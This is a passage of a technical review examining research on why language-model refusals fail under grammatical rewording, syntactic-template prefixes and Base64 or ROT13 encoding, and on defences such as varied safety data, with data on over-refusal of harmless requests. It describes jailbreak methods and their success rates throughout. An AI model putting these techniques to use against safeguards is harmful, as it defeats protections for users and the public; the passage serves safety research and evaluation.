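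That fault cannot explain the steady 70%. In the data from Klerings and colleagues, the harmful and harmless training requests were all commands, so the probe could not use the command form to tell them apart. It more plausibly relied on vocabulary, since rewriting a sentence keeps most of its nouns. Wang and colleagues found that their probes wrongly flagged 40 to 80% of harmless questions containing alarming words.

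More direct evidence comes from the same experiments, in which three models correctly classified between 96.5% and 99.8% of harmful requests when asked. Wang and colleagues did not repeat this with different grammatical forms, which would be a better test than the probe. Andriushchenko and Flammarion did look at summaries of o1's reasoning about past-tense requests. Some included an acknowledgement that the request might be harmful, but the model then treated it as historical and answered. Models probably recognize the harm in many of the rewritten requests they answer, though nobody has measured how many.

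### Finding what feeds the refusal signal

Klerings and colleagues next looked for the signal that might cause the difference. They worked backwards from the refusal direction in Gemma-2 2B to identify which earlier activity contributes to it.

Raw activations are hard to interpret because each vector mixes many properties of the text. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks the vector into simpler parts. It has a large dictionary of directions, called features, and learns to rebuild each vector x from only a few of them:

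x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, fᵢ is how active the feature is, and b is a constant. Most of the fᵢ are zero for any given text. Ideally each feature corresponds to something a person can recognize, such as a topic or a type of phrase.

The method for connecting features to refusal comes from Lee, Breck and Arditi (2025), in *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*. They measured the refusal signal R, which is how far the residual stream at layer 15 lies along the refusal direction. Then they calculated its gradient, ∇R, at an earlier layer. The gradient indicates which small change at that layer would increase R fastest, so each feature gets a score:

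scoreᵢ = dᵢ · ∇R

A high score means that strengthening the feature slightly would strengthen the refusal signal considerably. Lee, Breck and Arditi used this score on three requests that the model answered but might easily have refused. One was a request for a strategy for hugging a person. The highest-scoring feature responded to sexual content, and when the researchers strengthened it, the model refused on the grounds that it would not produce sexually explicit material.

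The calculation works best near the border between answering and refusing. Arditi later commented that the three examples were "very cherry-picked" and that features are less interpretable for requests far from the border. Klerings and colleagues stayed near the border by using harmful conditional requests that Gemma had answered. They averaged the scores over these requests and kept only features that, in a separate set of texts, were more active in commands than in conditionals. From the 50 highest-scoring features in each of the first five layers, they picked those whose descriptions suggested grammar or phrasing.

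The check on grammar was fairly loose. A feature passed if there was any positive difference in its average activity between the two kinds of sentence. The commands came from a television comedy and from Wikipedia discussions about deleting articles, while the conditionals came from a general collection of English, so a feature could have passed because of differences in subject or style rather than grammar.

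### Strengthening and weakening feature 3347

The feature with the strongest effect was number 3347 in layer 5, automatically described as "imperative forms of verbs and expressions related to actions or commands". Klerings and colleagues added its direction to the residual stream at every token of the prompt and let the model answer.

Gemma had answered 97 harmful requests across the seven forms other than commands. With the feature strengthened, it refused all 97, although the search for the feature had used only conditionals. Three randomly chosen features, added in the same way, produced refusals in only 18% of cases on average.

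This shows that feature 3347 can cause refusals, but the random features are a weak baseline. Klerings and colleagues chose feature 3347 because it should raise the refusal signal, but did not choose the random features that way. A fairer baseline would be other features with equally high scores but no connection to phrasing. The feature for sexual content, which has nothing to do with grammar, also caused a refusal. The researchers also added feature 3347 at 1.5 times its maximum recorded activity, which is more than ordinary wording would produce.

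Weakening the feature is a better test of whether refusals normally depend on it. Gemma refused all 100 harmful commands before the researchers subtracted the feature. Afterward, Gemma gave a harmful answer to 8 of them and some kind of compliant answer to 23, including replies that engaged with the topic without giving anything dangerous. Rewriting the commands as conditionals had produced 24 harmful answers. Subtracting the feature therefore reproduced only about a third of that effect, even though the researchers subtracted more than the feature's natural activity. Other features must contribute, or the rewriting must also change something else.

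The results were similar in two larger models. Strengthening a feature labelled "instructions" in Qwen-2.5 7B turned 97.2% of harmful answers into refusals, and strengthening one labelled "phrases related to getting guidance or instructions" in Llama-3.1 8B did the same for 98.2%. Weakening these features made the models comply with 23.0% and 3.1% of harmful commands, respectively.

These labels leave it uncertain whether the models respond to grammar as such, because another program writes them after seeing the texts that activate each feature most. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that both appeared to represent the colour green. Only one affected the answer when a model had to name the colour of grass, while the other mattered when the question was about the colour's numerical code. Anthropic's researchers then asked Claude Opus 4.7 to pick which of several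 similar-looking features would change an answer. It scored 0.457 from the usual example texts, on a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing gives about 0.5. Adding other information about the features, including what they connect to later in the network, improved the score to 0.355.

A feature described as tracking imperatives might therefore track something broader, such as whether the user is asking for instructions. That would help explain why Gemma refused harmful statements almost as reliably as commands, even though a statement like "I would like to know how to bake bread" is not an imperative. Two of the other features that caused refusals in more than 90% of cases also had descriptions that mention "how to", which appears in questions as well as commands. If so, the relevant distinction is between asking for instructions and asking about a subject, which grammar only partly reflects.

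### Harm and form together

Strengthening feature 3347 also made Gemma refuse harmless requests, but less often. It turned between 49% and 66% of the model's answers to borderline harmless requests into refusals, depending on the grammatical form. Klerings and colleagues also gave three other models 60 everyday requests written as commands, and the models refused at most 1% of them despite the command form. The same models refused 10 to 35% of the borderline harmless commands and 90 to 99% of the harmful ones.

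Klerings and colleagues describe this as a "soft AND-gate", in which harmful content and command form jointly lead to refusal. A simple sum would behave the same way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model refuses when a request's total score passes 10, that command form adds 3 points, and that harmful content adds 0 to 12. An everyday command with 1 point for harm scores 4, so the model answers it. A request with 8 points for harm scores 11 as a command, which the model refuses, but only 8 as a conditional, which it answers. The model refuses a request with 12 points for harm in any form.

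Gemma refused 76 of the 100 harmful conditionals at the first attempt, so a request does not have to be a command to be refused, although Klerings and colleagues conclude that a command is "a necessary but not sufficient condition for refusal". Form seems to decide the outcome mainly for borderline requests. That would also help explain why subtracting the feature had so little effect on commands, since many of them may be obviously harmful enough to trigger a refusal without it.

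Separate work on tense supports the idea that several signals contribute. Park, Park and Kang (2025), in *ASGuard*, compared requests that a model refused in the present tense but answered in the past tense with requests that it refused in both. They looked for attention heads that mattered only in the first group. Switching these heads off lowered the success of past-tense requests by 4 to 13 percentage points in four models, compared with 1 or 2 points for random heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe on the most informative of these heads distinguished past from present tense 77% of the time.

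Park and colleagues suggest that the heads mark a request as historical and so keep the refusal from starting. Switching them off in Llama lowered the success rate from 42% to 29%, so the heads, like feature 3347, explain some of the effect but not most of it.

### Grammar in the training data

A model could have learned to associate refusal with commands if most of its training examples were commands. Klerings and colleagues counted the commands and questions in the post-training data of three open model families, classifying each English prompt by its last sentence.

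| Model family | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3 | 87% commands | 81% | 84% |
| Tulu-3 | 73% | 82% | 60% |
| Apertus | 59% | 81% | none listed |

Between 96% and 97% of the prompts were in the active voice. In Olmo-3 and Tulu-3, the gap between forms existed after supervised fine-tuning. Later stages widened it for some forms and narrowed it for others.

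The counts fit the explanation only loosely. Apertus had the smallest share of commands in its fine-tuning data, yet its 8-billion-parameter model had the widest gap of all 16 models. This does not refute the hypothesis, because the model families differ in many other ways, but the gap did not simply grow with the share of commands. The safety examples in Olmo-3 and Tulu-3 were also more evenly balanced between commands and questions than the data as a whole, so those models were trained on refusals of questions. Klerings and colleagues suggest that the imbalance in the rest of the data outweighed the effect of these examples.

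*Safety Mirage* (2025) similarly reports that biased fine-tuning data led models that process both images and text to associate superficial wording with safety, so they answered some harmful requests and refused some harmless ones. In *When Style Breaks Safety*, Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) took 2,134 harmful requests and removed phrases that specify the style of an answer, such as "create a list of", leaving only the subject. Of 36 models, 32 gave harmful answers more often when the phrase was present. Part of that difference may arise because a bare subject gives a model less to carry out.

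Xiao and colleagues tested the cause by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 1,000 harmless instructions. When the instructions asked for lists, the model became more willing to answer harmful requests for lists, and the same happened with poems. These instructions were commands, the form that made Gemma more likely to refuse, so commands evidently have no fixed effect on safety. The model may learn to refuse or answer requests with a given wording depending on which response appears with that wording more often.

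### Retraining with varied safety examples

Klerings and colleagues tested the training-data explanation by changing the data in the fine-tuning experiment on Llama-3.1-8B described earlier. That experiment compared a model trained without safety examples with one whose safety examples were all commands. A third version had safety examples rewritten in varied forms, again making up 1% of the data. All three used a 10% sample of the Tulu-3 fine-tuning data. The table gives the share of harmful requests that each version answered at least once in ten attempts.

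| Form of the test request | No safety examples | Safety examples as commands | Safety examples in varied forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command | 38% | 0% | 23% |
| Statement | 27% | 5% | 7% |
| Conditional | 90% | 85% | 8% |
| Nominalized | 68% | 56% | 10% |
| Present-tense question | 69% | 38% | 10% |
| Past-tense question | 86% | 58% | 10% |
| Future-tense question | 76% | 40% | 11% |
| Passive question | 76% | 49% | 13% |

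Safety examples written as commands reduced the success rate of requests phrased as conditionals only from 90% to 85%, while examples in varied grammatical forms reduced it to 8%. Averaged over the eight forms, the success rate was 66% without safety examples, 41% with commands alone and 11.5% with varied forms. This is strong evidence that the grammatical form of the safety examples can determine which requests a model refuses.

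The improvement came with weaker refusal of commands, whose success rate rose from 0% to 23%. The paper's abstract lists a drop in the worst case from 85% to 8%, but those figures are for conditionals, and the worst case after the change was actually the 23% for commands. Klerings and colleagues suggest that this rate rose because rewriting the safety examples left fewer of them as commands, while most of the harmless training data still consisted of commands that the model learned to carry out. They expect the effect to shrink with more data, since they used only a tenth of the original collection.

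The first column shows that even without safety examples, the model answered 90% of conditionals and only 38% of commands. Safety training on commands widened this gap from 52 points to 85. The model may have learned some reluctance from assistant-style conversations in its pretraining data, or the conditionals may have been easier to answer because they asked for an explanation rather than a finished product. Either way, the form of the safety examples accounts for only part of the 85-point gap, even though varying that form removed nearly all of it.

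The experiment also exaggerates the imbalance in real training data, since the safety examples in Tulu-3 were not all commands. The same language model, following the same instructions, rewrote both the training examples and the test requests, so the results show that a model can learn to refuse harmful requests in the forms it was trained on. Testing the model on a form left out of training would show whether it had learned to ignore form.

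### The cost of refusing more forms

Training on the varied examples did little harm to general ability compared with training on commands. Scores for mathematics, common sense and following instructions rose slightly, and the score for general knowledge fell from 63.7% to 62.9%. These tests do not measure whether the model refuses more harmless requests, which is the main risk of this remedy. If safety examples come in unusual forms and harmless ones remain mostly commands, a model could learn to treat the unusual forms as a sign of harm.

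Earlier attempts to correct the past-tense problem also made models refuse more harmless requests. Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on a mixture of ordinary conversations and refusals of past-tense requests. When refusals made up 2% of the mixture, the share of past-tense attacks that succeeded within 20 attempts fell from 74% to 24%, while the share of borderline harmless requests the model refused rose from 3% to 6%. With 5% refusals, no attacks succeeded, but the model refused 22% of the borderline requests. With 30% refusals, it refused 61% of them.

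Park and colleagues saw worse results in smaller models. Plain fine-tuning stopped all past-tense attacks on Qwen2.5-7B, but the model then refused 98.5% of a set of harmless requests that look risky. Their more targeted method weakens the tense-related attention heads while the model learns to refuse, then restores them. In Llama-3.1-8B, it cut the success rate of past-tense attacks from 42% to 8% with no loss of general knowledge, but refusals of the harmless requests still rose from 29% to 67%.

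Xiao and colleagues had more success when they wrote the safety examples in the same style as the harmless training data. A small number of these examples preserved safety in three models, which still adapted to new styles about as well as with other methods. Klerings and colleagues varied only the safety examples, but this result suggests varying the harmless ones too, so that neither group has a distinctive form.

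Defences designed for other jailbreaks gave limited help. One trains a model to return to a refusal after a harmful answer has begun. In Gemma-2 9B, it narrowed the gap between commands and the worst form only from 25 points to 19. Another, called circuit breakers, disrupts the internal representation of harmful content. According to Klerings and colleagues, it reliably took effect on harmful commands, but most requests in other forms led to ordinary refusals instead. It also increased refusals of harmless requests.

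Klerings and colleagues tested only in English, and their counts of training data covered commands, questions and voice, but not conditionals or nominalized requests. They regard the retraining mainly as a test of the cause, because no dataset can balance every feature of language that a model might associate with refusal. As a more general solution, they suggest restricting which internal signals can influence refusal, or teaching safety earlier in training, when a model encounters a much wider range of language.

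## Adding sentence patterns from harmless tasks

Someone can also leave a request's wording unchanged and add a phrase before or after it. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) propose that the grammar of the added phrase could make a refusal less likely. They argue that models learn to associate certain sentence patterns with certain subjects or tasks. If a pattern comes from a task that never called for a refusal in training, such as a reasoning exercise, a model may treat a harmful request containing that pattern as another exercise.

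### Patterns of parts of speech

A syntactic template is a sequence of parts of speech that occurs often in a body of text. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) gives the pair "We must carefully observe the rules" and "We can barely see the stars", which have the same sequence (pronoun, modal verb, adverb, verb, article, noun) but unrelated meanings. A template is more specific than a grammatical form such as the command, because two commands can have quite different sequences.

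Models learn these patterns early in pretraining. Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024) found in *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text* that 76% of the templates in model-written text also occurred in pretraining data, compared with 35% for human-written text. After 4 billion tokens of pretraining, the model OLMo-7B already predicted templates better than other word sequences.

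A correlation is spurious if it holds in the training data but has nothing to do with what the task is really about. *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength* describes a model that learned to distinguish computer code from prose using only Spanish code and English prose. When it later received Spanish prose or English code, it classified the text by language. For sentence patterns, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues call a template τ spuriously predictive in a subject area d if

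P(τ | d) ≫ P(τ)

which means that the template is much more common in that subject area than in the data as a whole. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the pattern of "Where is Paris located?" made up 20% of geography questions but 1% of all questions. It would then be a good clue to geography, although nothing in the pattern concerns places. The formula describes only the data, so finding out whether a model relies on the clue takes an experiment.

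### Five versions of a question

The experiments compare five versions of a sentence, which the paper illustrates with a question about Paris.

| Version | Example | Same pattern? | Same meaning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Where is Paris located? | Yes | Yes |
| Synonym | Whereabouts is Paris situated? | Yes | Yes |
| Antonym | Where is Paris undefined? | Yes | No |
| Disfluent (random words) | Quickly sit Paris clouded? | Yes | No |
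| Paraphrase | Can you tell me where to find Paris? | No | Yes |

A model asked "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" still answered "France". This example proves little by itself, because a model might answer "France" to almost any puzzling sentence that mentions Paris. Shaib and colleagues therefore also tested sentence patterns from another subject area. A model that relies on the pattern should do worse with an unfamiliar one, whereas a model that has only memorized the pair "Paris" and "France" should do equally well with any pattern.

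### Training with one pattern per subject

To control what the models learned, the researchers fine-tuned OLMo-2 models of three sizes on 21,606 sentences built from Wikipedia facts. Each sentence linked a pair such as Paris and France. The facts were of 17 kinds, including a place's country and a work's genre, and each kind had one sentence pattern of its own. The models then had to complete sentences with the right name or word. The table shows their accuracy with the pattern they had learned for that kind of fact, and then with a pattern from another subject area.

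| Version | 1 billion parameters | 7 billion | 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 93% → 42% | 92% → 51% | 94% → 40% |
| Synonym | 91% → 40% | 91% → 43% | 93% → 42% |
| Antonym | 90% → 41% | 90% → 49% | 93% → 56% |
| Disfluent | 24% → 25% | 22% → 27% | 13% → 24% |
| Paraphrase | 53% → 44% | 75% → 63% | 84% → 50% |

With the exact wording from training, accuracy fell by 41 to 54 percentage points when the sentence came from another subject area. The largest model had the biggest drop. Versions of the models without post-training had similar drops, so post-training was not the cause.

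However, the models had few other clues, because Shaib and colleagues deliberately wrote the training sentences so that they never stated the relation between the two names. In the sentence for countries, the first name "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" the second. A model could learn that this sentence called for a country only from the sentence's form and wording. The experiment therefore shows that models can use such clues, but not that they prefer them to a clear meaning.

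Some answers scored as wrong were also reasonable. One model had to complete a sentence linking Catalonia "with its corresponding", a phrase used in training to ask what kind of thing something was. The model answered "province", but the answer counted as correct was "Spain", which would have been ungrammatical.

The low scores for random words are harder to reconcile with the paper's explanation. These sentences, such as "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", kept the learned sequence of parts of speech, yet the trained models completed at most 24% of them correctly and did no better with the learned pattern than with one from another subject. The 13-billion-parameter model scored only 13% on random words, compared with 84% on paraphrases, which changed the pattern. In the paper's example for countries, the paraphrase still contained the phrase "fundamental association", so familiar words may have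 mattered more than grammar.

Shaib and colleagues rely more on the antonyms, where accuracy stayed at 90% or more with the learned pattern, and conclude that syntax can override meaning. But in the antonym version of the country sentence, one name is thought "to lack a superficial detachment with" the other. Lacking a detachment is close to having an association, so the two reversals largely cancel out.

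### Tests on finished models

The researchers also looked for the same behaviour in models they had not trained. They used tasks from FlanV2, a collection of training examples made by inserting content into a fixed set of instructions. One task was to label tweets as positive, negative or neutral. When the researchers replaced words in the instructions with synonyms, OLMo-2-7B's accuracy was 85% with patterns that counted as familiar and 48% with the others. The figures for GPT-4o were 69% and 36%.

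The way the patterns were sorted weakens this comparison. A pattern counted as familiar for an example if the model answered the original instruction correctly, and as unfamiliar if it didn't. A confusing instruction would therefore count as unfamiliar, and its synonym version would probably be confusing too. The gap could appear even if the model had never associated a pattern with a subject.

OLMo-2-7B is also the only model in this test known to have trained on these tasks, so Shaib and colleagues call their results for GPT-4o and Llama-4-Maverick "speculative." Llama's accuracy with synonyms was 33% on tweets with either kind of pattern. On a second task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, it was 84% with one kind and 81% with the other. The researchers took these scores as a sign of memorization instead. The samples may also have been small, since all four of Llama's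 scores on tweets with familiar patterns are multiples of one-sixth.

### Effects on refusal

For the refusal test, Shaib and colleagues gave OLMo-2-7B-Instruct 1,000 harmful requests from a dataset called WildJailbreak. They then added a phrase from one of two harmless parts of the model's training data, written-out reasoning or mathematics. Each phrase came in the same five versions as before. The model refused 40% of the requests with nothing added, and the table shows how often it refused them with each addition.

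| Version of the phrase | Reasoning, before the request | Reasoning, after | Mathematics, before | Mathematics, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 2.5% | 12.9% | 48.1% | 65.2% |
| Synonym | 35.7% | 38.2% | 25.1% | 66.2% |
| Antonym | 19.5% | 25.9% | 18.9% | 49.4% |
| Disfluent | 21.5% | 54.9% | 44.9% | 50.5% |
| Paraphrase | 34.9% | 27.1% | 54.5% | 78.5% |

The best-known result is the 2.5% refusal rate with the exact reasoning phrase, which reduced refusals from about 400 to 25. That drop is far too large to be chance. Nine of the ten reasoning conditions lowered the refusal rate, although two or three of the reductions were small.

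Sentence patterns from mathematics problems raised the refusal rate in eight of ten conditions, in one case to almost double the baseline. The paper's text nevertheless says that these patterns reduce refusals, only less severely, and its results table marks increases of 8.2 and 25.3 points with downward arrows. Mathematics problems are as harmless as reasoning exercises, so if a pattern from a harmless task signalled that no refusal was needed, the mathematics patterns should have lowered the rate too.

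The results for reasoning phrases also don't point to grammar as the cause. The synonym version kept the pattern and meaning of the exact phrase, but the model still refused 35.7% of the requests. It refused about as many, 34.9%, with a paraphrase that had a different pattern. When the phrase came after the request, the paraphrase lowered the refusal rate more than the synonym version did. The exact words seem to have mattered much more than the sequence of parts of speech. By the paper's own classification, if the exact wording succeeds and synonyms have little success, this suggests that the model has memorized a prompt rather than associated a pattern with a subject.

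### Other explanations

The reasoning phrase was itself an instruction, so the model may have followed it instead of judging the request. This would be closer to competing objectives than to mismatched generalization. It would also affect what the figures mean, because a reply that does some other task is not a refusal but may be harmless. Shaib and colleagues print several harmful replies, so some of the non-refusals were real safety failures, but their main measurement, the refusal rate, does not show how many.

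Added text can also change how often a model refuses, even if the text doesn't resemble any particular task. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) put unrelated documents or chat histories before prompts from other jailbreak methods. With the documents, the refusal rate of gpt-oss-120b fell from 82% to 76%, while that of Gemini-2.5-Pro rose from 38% to 49%. Refusals of harmless questions stayed about the same or fell, so Gemini had not become more reluctant to answer in general. Lee and colleagues suggest that the unrelated text made signs of a jailbreak easier to notice, but they did not test this.

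Their additions were usually thousands of words long, so they are only a rough comparison for a short phrase. Still, they show that a change in refusals is not enough to conclude that a model recognized a sentence pattern. A better control would add phrases of the same length that are not typical of any training task. Adding the phrases to harmless requests would also help, by showing whether the mathematics phrases made OLMo refuse more requests of every kind.

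The results are harder to generalize because OLMo already failed to refuse 60% of the requests at baseline, although its training data included examples from the same dataset, WildJailbreak. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), which introduced the dataset, describes 262,000 synthetic examples that include both plain and disguised harmful requests. The dataset appears to be difficult, since Ettinger and colleagues report lower refusal scores on its harmful requests than on HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, for every model version they compared. An added phrase might have less effect on a model that refuses such requests firmly.

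There is even less evidence about commercial models. The paper's abstract says that the method can bypass refusals in GPT-4o, but the 1,000-request test covered only OLMo. For OpenAI's models, the main example is GPT-4o-mini's answer to a question about how to do badly in a job interview, which is not a dangerous request. OpenAI has not published the model's training data, so outsiders can't check whether the added pattern was common in it. Shaib and colleagues did not test reasoning models, which might recognize the added phrase as irrelevant while working through the request, or might be distracted by it.

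Other research supports the broader idea that spurious correlations can affect refusal. In controlled training, *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) found that stronger spurious correlations made models less likely to decline questions about people they knew nothing about. Increasing the model size from 100 million to 1 billion parameters did not help. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) found, by contrast, that models trained on refusals with a fixed opening refused more harmless requests than models trained only on the reasons for declining, even when the opening contained no safety-related words. Neither experiment added a sentence pattern to a harmful request, so the results make the proposed mechanism more plausible but do not confirm it.

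### Press accounts

Zewe's MIT News article, *Researchers discover a shortcoming that makes LLMs less reliable*, made the findings sound more certain than they were. Zewe wrote that models often still answered correctly "in each instance", even when the question was nonsense. In the controlled experiment, accuracy was only 13 to 24% on sentences that used random words in the learned pattern. Zewe also described how a pattern from a safe dataset could override a refusal, but did not mention that most of the mathematics phrases increased refusals.

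In *Who needs coding?*, Hurley (2025) presented the association between grammar and subject as established in tests that included Llama-4-Maverick and GPT-4o. The paper's abstract gives the same impression, and the qualifications come only later in the text.

### More varied training data

Shaib and colleagues recommend using a wider range of sentence patterns within each subject area of the training data, but they did not test this. The closest evidence comes from Klerings and colleagues, whose varied safety examples made a model refuse harmful requests phrased in many more grammatical forms.

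If the exact wording of a phrase matters more than its grammar, varying sentence patterns may not be enough. Developers could also vary the stock instructions that collections such as FlanV2 repeat, and include some of those instructions in safety examples, so that a model learns to refuse a harmful request even when it comes with a familiar task instruction.

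## Base64 and simple ciphers

Scrambling, rewording and added phrases leave much of a request in ordinary words or letters. An encoding replaces the whole text with what looks like gibberish, but anyone who knows the scheme can recover the original exactly, without the ambiguity that scrambling sometimes creates.

### How Base64 and ROT13 work

Base64 lets systems built for text carry other data, such as images attached to emails. A computer normally stores each letter of plain English as one byte, which is eight binary digits, or bits. Base64 takes three bytes at a time and divides their 24 bits into four groups of six. Six bits can represent any number from 0 to 63, and each number stands for one printable character: A to Z for 0 to 25, a to z for 26 to 51, the ten digits for 52 to 61, and two symbols for 62 and 63. The table shows how Base64 encodes the first three letters of "Paris".

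| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Letters | P, a, r |
| Three bytes | 01010000 01100001 01110010 |
| Four groups of six bits | 010100 000110 000101 110010 |
| Numbers | 20, 6, 5, 50 |
| Base64 characters | U, G, F, y |

The last two letters, "is", supply only 16 bits. The encoder adds two zeros to complete a third group and puts an equals sign in the fourth place, which gives "aXM=". The whole word becomes "UGFyaXM=". Encoded text is about a third longer than the original. (Wei and colleagues describe Base64 as turning each byte into three characters, but the ratio is four characters to three bytes.)

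A letter-shift cipher moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The version called ROT13 moves each letter 13 places. If A is 0 and Z is 25, the letter at position p becomes the letter at position

(p + 13) mod 26

where "mod 26" means going back to A after Z. "Paris" becomes "Cnevf", and a second shift of 13 restores it.

ROT13 always turns "Paris" into "Cnevf", but a word's Base64 form depends on where it falls in the groups of three bytes that Base64 encodes together. "Paris" by itself becomes "UGFyaXM=", but with one space in front it becomes "IFBhcmlz". A word can therefore take three quite different forms in Base64, and the neighbouring letters may alter the characters at its edges.

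### How a model could learn to decode

Program code, emails and web pages contain a lot of Base64, and programming tutorials often print an encoded string next to the plain text. Learning how the two correspond helps a model predict such pages during pretraining, and Wei and colleagues likewise conjectured that large models learn Base64 at that stage. Base64 encodes text in successive groups of three letters, and the same group always gives the same four characters, so a model could learn common pairs such as "Par" and "UGFy" much as it learns vocabulary. ROT13 has a simpler rule but is probably rarer in pretraining text, which might explain why GPT-4 handled Base64 better in the experiments below.

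A model has to do more to decode text than to read a misspelling. The tokens of "lcoated" still contain most of the letters of "located" in order, and a model's early layers can often combine such fragments into the right word. In a Base64 string, the tokens do not spell any part of the word. The tokenizer may also split a group of four characters, so that a single token contains parts of two groups. The experiments that traced how early layers assemble words did not include encoded text, so they do not explain how a model decodes it.

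Decoding mistakes can also be harder to notice, because they may produce a different but sensible word. Wei and colleagues published an example in which a model was asked in ROT13 where to buy unlicensed guns and recommended websites for fonts. A model can reduce such errors by writing out the decoded text before it answers. One of GPT-4's published refusals begins by restating the harmful request in plain English.

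### The 2023 experiments

Wei and colleagues tested GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo in April and May 2023. Their main set contained 32 harmful requests taken or adapted from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety testing, so the companies had probably trained their models to refuse similar content. Each model replied once to every version of a request, always choosing the most likely next token. The researchers labelled the replies by hand. They also asked a harmless question whose answer was "unicorn" to check whether a model could read each kind of distortion.

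Each table cell gives the percentages of requests that the model answered, refused, and handled unclearly, in that order.

| Form of the request | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3 / 94 / 3 | 0 / 100 / 0 | 3 / 97 / 0 |
| Base64, with a plain reply | 9 / 88 / 3 | 0 / 97 / 3 | 0 / 53 / 47 |
| Base64, with the reply also in Base64 | 34 / 66 / 0 | 38 / 56 / 6 | 3 / 6 / 91 |
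| ROT13 | 16 / 22 / 62 | 3 / 6 / 91 | 6 / 19 / 75 |
| Vowels removed | 16 / 81 / 3 | 6 / 91 / 3 | 9 / 56 / 34 |
| Look-alike characters | 9 / 84 / 6 | 0 / 100 / 0 | 6 / 91 / 3 |

GPT-4 and Claude answered about a third of the 32 Base64 requests when the reply was also in Base64. When they could reply normally, GPT-4 answered three and Claude answered none. Their refusal training therefore covered Base64 requests better than one would expect, given that Base64 is the paper's leading example of mismatched generalization.

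Encoding only the reply had little effect either, producing two harmful answers from GPT-4 and one from Claude. Wei and colleagues suggest that encoding both the prompt and the reply works because a model's refusal depends partly on the text it has already decoded and written. The training data probably also contained very few refusals in Base64, which would make such a refusal unlikely. If so, the safety training failed to cover an unusual form of output as well as input.

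The paper concludes that encoding the request matters more than encoding the reply, but the evidence is weak. Results for the two versions differed by only one request for both GPT-4 and Claude, and in opposite directions. A version with the encoded text and no instructions gives the claim some support, since GPT-4 answered five of those requests. A second set of 317 requests gives no better estimate for Base64 alone, because the researchers used it only for their three strongest prompts, which relied on role play or combined several techniques.

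GPT-3.5 Turbo failed the "unicorn" question in every Base64 version. When both the request and the reply were in Base64, it answered only 3% of the harmful requests, the same share as in plain text, but it refused just 6%. Almost all its other replies were unclear, so it answered few requests because it failed to understand them. When only the request was in Base64, it refused 53%, although it apparently could not read such text. A refusal of an encoded request is therefore weak evidence that the model recognized the harm.

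### Must safety be as capable as the model?

GPT-4 could follow Base64 instructions, which GPT-3.5 could not, but it refused harmful ones less reliably than in plain text. This led Wei and colleagues to argue for safety-capability parity, meaning that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect. They expected later models to understand more encodings, such as ROT13, and safety training would have to cover each of them too. A weaker model could not filter requests it could not decode, and even human reviewers might need help.

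Models' abilities have grown, as predicted. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on biology research tasks while instructing it to work in ROT13. Its score fell by only 1.7%, although it did not use the cipher throughout. Later studies of ciphers have generally found that more capable models understand more encoded requests and can therefore answer harmful ones that weaker models fail to decode.

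Whether models become more vulnerable as a result depends on the safeguards. Zhu and colleagues tested 28 jailbreaks, 19 of which used ciphers. Most of the 28 do not get past the filters that Anthropic now uses. A filter can block anything that looks encoded without decoding it, but it has to be able to read the text to let harmless encoded requests through.

Parity between a model's ability to decode requests and its ability to refuse them is not enough to prevent jailbreaks either. The same network in GPT-4 does both, so the two abilities can hardly differ in sophistication, yet GPT-4 answered some harmful requests that it had evidently decoded. Training against one kind of jailbreak may also do little to prevent others. Claude v1.3 answered three of the 32 harmful requests with one of four role-play prompts and none with the other three. Wei and colleagues took this resistance as a sign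 that Claude had been trained against harmful role play, but it still answered many of the Base64 requests.

The argument for parity is therefore strongest for filters that must judge a request's meaning. Refusal training has to make the model apply what it has learned to every form of text it understands.

### An unfamiliar format with a known meaning

Nobody outside OpenAI and Anthropic could check whether the 2023 models had seen encoded requests in safety training. Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* by training small models from scratch on a miniature language they invented.

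Each input in this language has two task tokens and a string of 15 to 25 symbols. A task token stands for a fixed rule that replaces each symbol with another. The model has to apply both rules in turn and write the result. The task tokens are like the verb in "Design a bicycle", and the string is like the object. Whether an input is safe depends on the combination, just as designing a bicycle is harmless but designing a bomb is not. In safety training, the models learned to refuse unsafe inputs by answering with only a "null" symbol.

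The language had 12 task tokens, and the models learned all of them before safety training, which used only ten. Each of the two omitted tokens meant exactly the same as one of the ten. An unsafe input with an omitted token therefore expressed something that safety training had covered, but in a form absent from that training. The mismatched generalization account describes a harmful request in Base64 the same way.

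The table gives results for three training methods at the higher of two learning rates. The percentages are shares of output symbols.

| Safety training method | Familiar safe inputs: instruction followed | Familiar unsafe inputs: "null" given | Unsafe inputs with an omitted token: instruction followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 99.9% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Preference tuning | 98.6% | 99.6% | 96.1% |
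| Unlearning (penalizing the unwanted output) | 99.8% | 99.9% | 98.5% |

Changing one token eliminated nearly all of the refusals, even though the other task token was familiar. The size of the change is less certain than it looks, because Jain and colleagues also report that the models followed instructions on 51.6%, 11.8% and 5.0% of familiar unsafe inputs under the three methods. Added to the refusal rates, these figures exceed 100%, so the two measurements must have used different outputs. The researchers may have supplied the beginning of the forbidden answer for one of the measurements. If so, the fair comparison for supervised fine-tuning is a rise from 51.6% to 100%.

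The models' activations show how the refusals failed. Safety training had separated the activations for safe and unsafe inputs into two clusters. For an input with activation a, the researchers calculated

τ = ‖a − μ_unsafe‖ − ‖a − μ_safe‖

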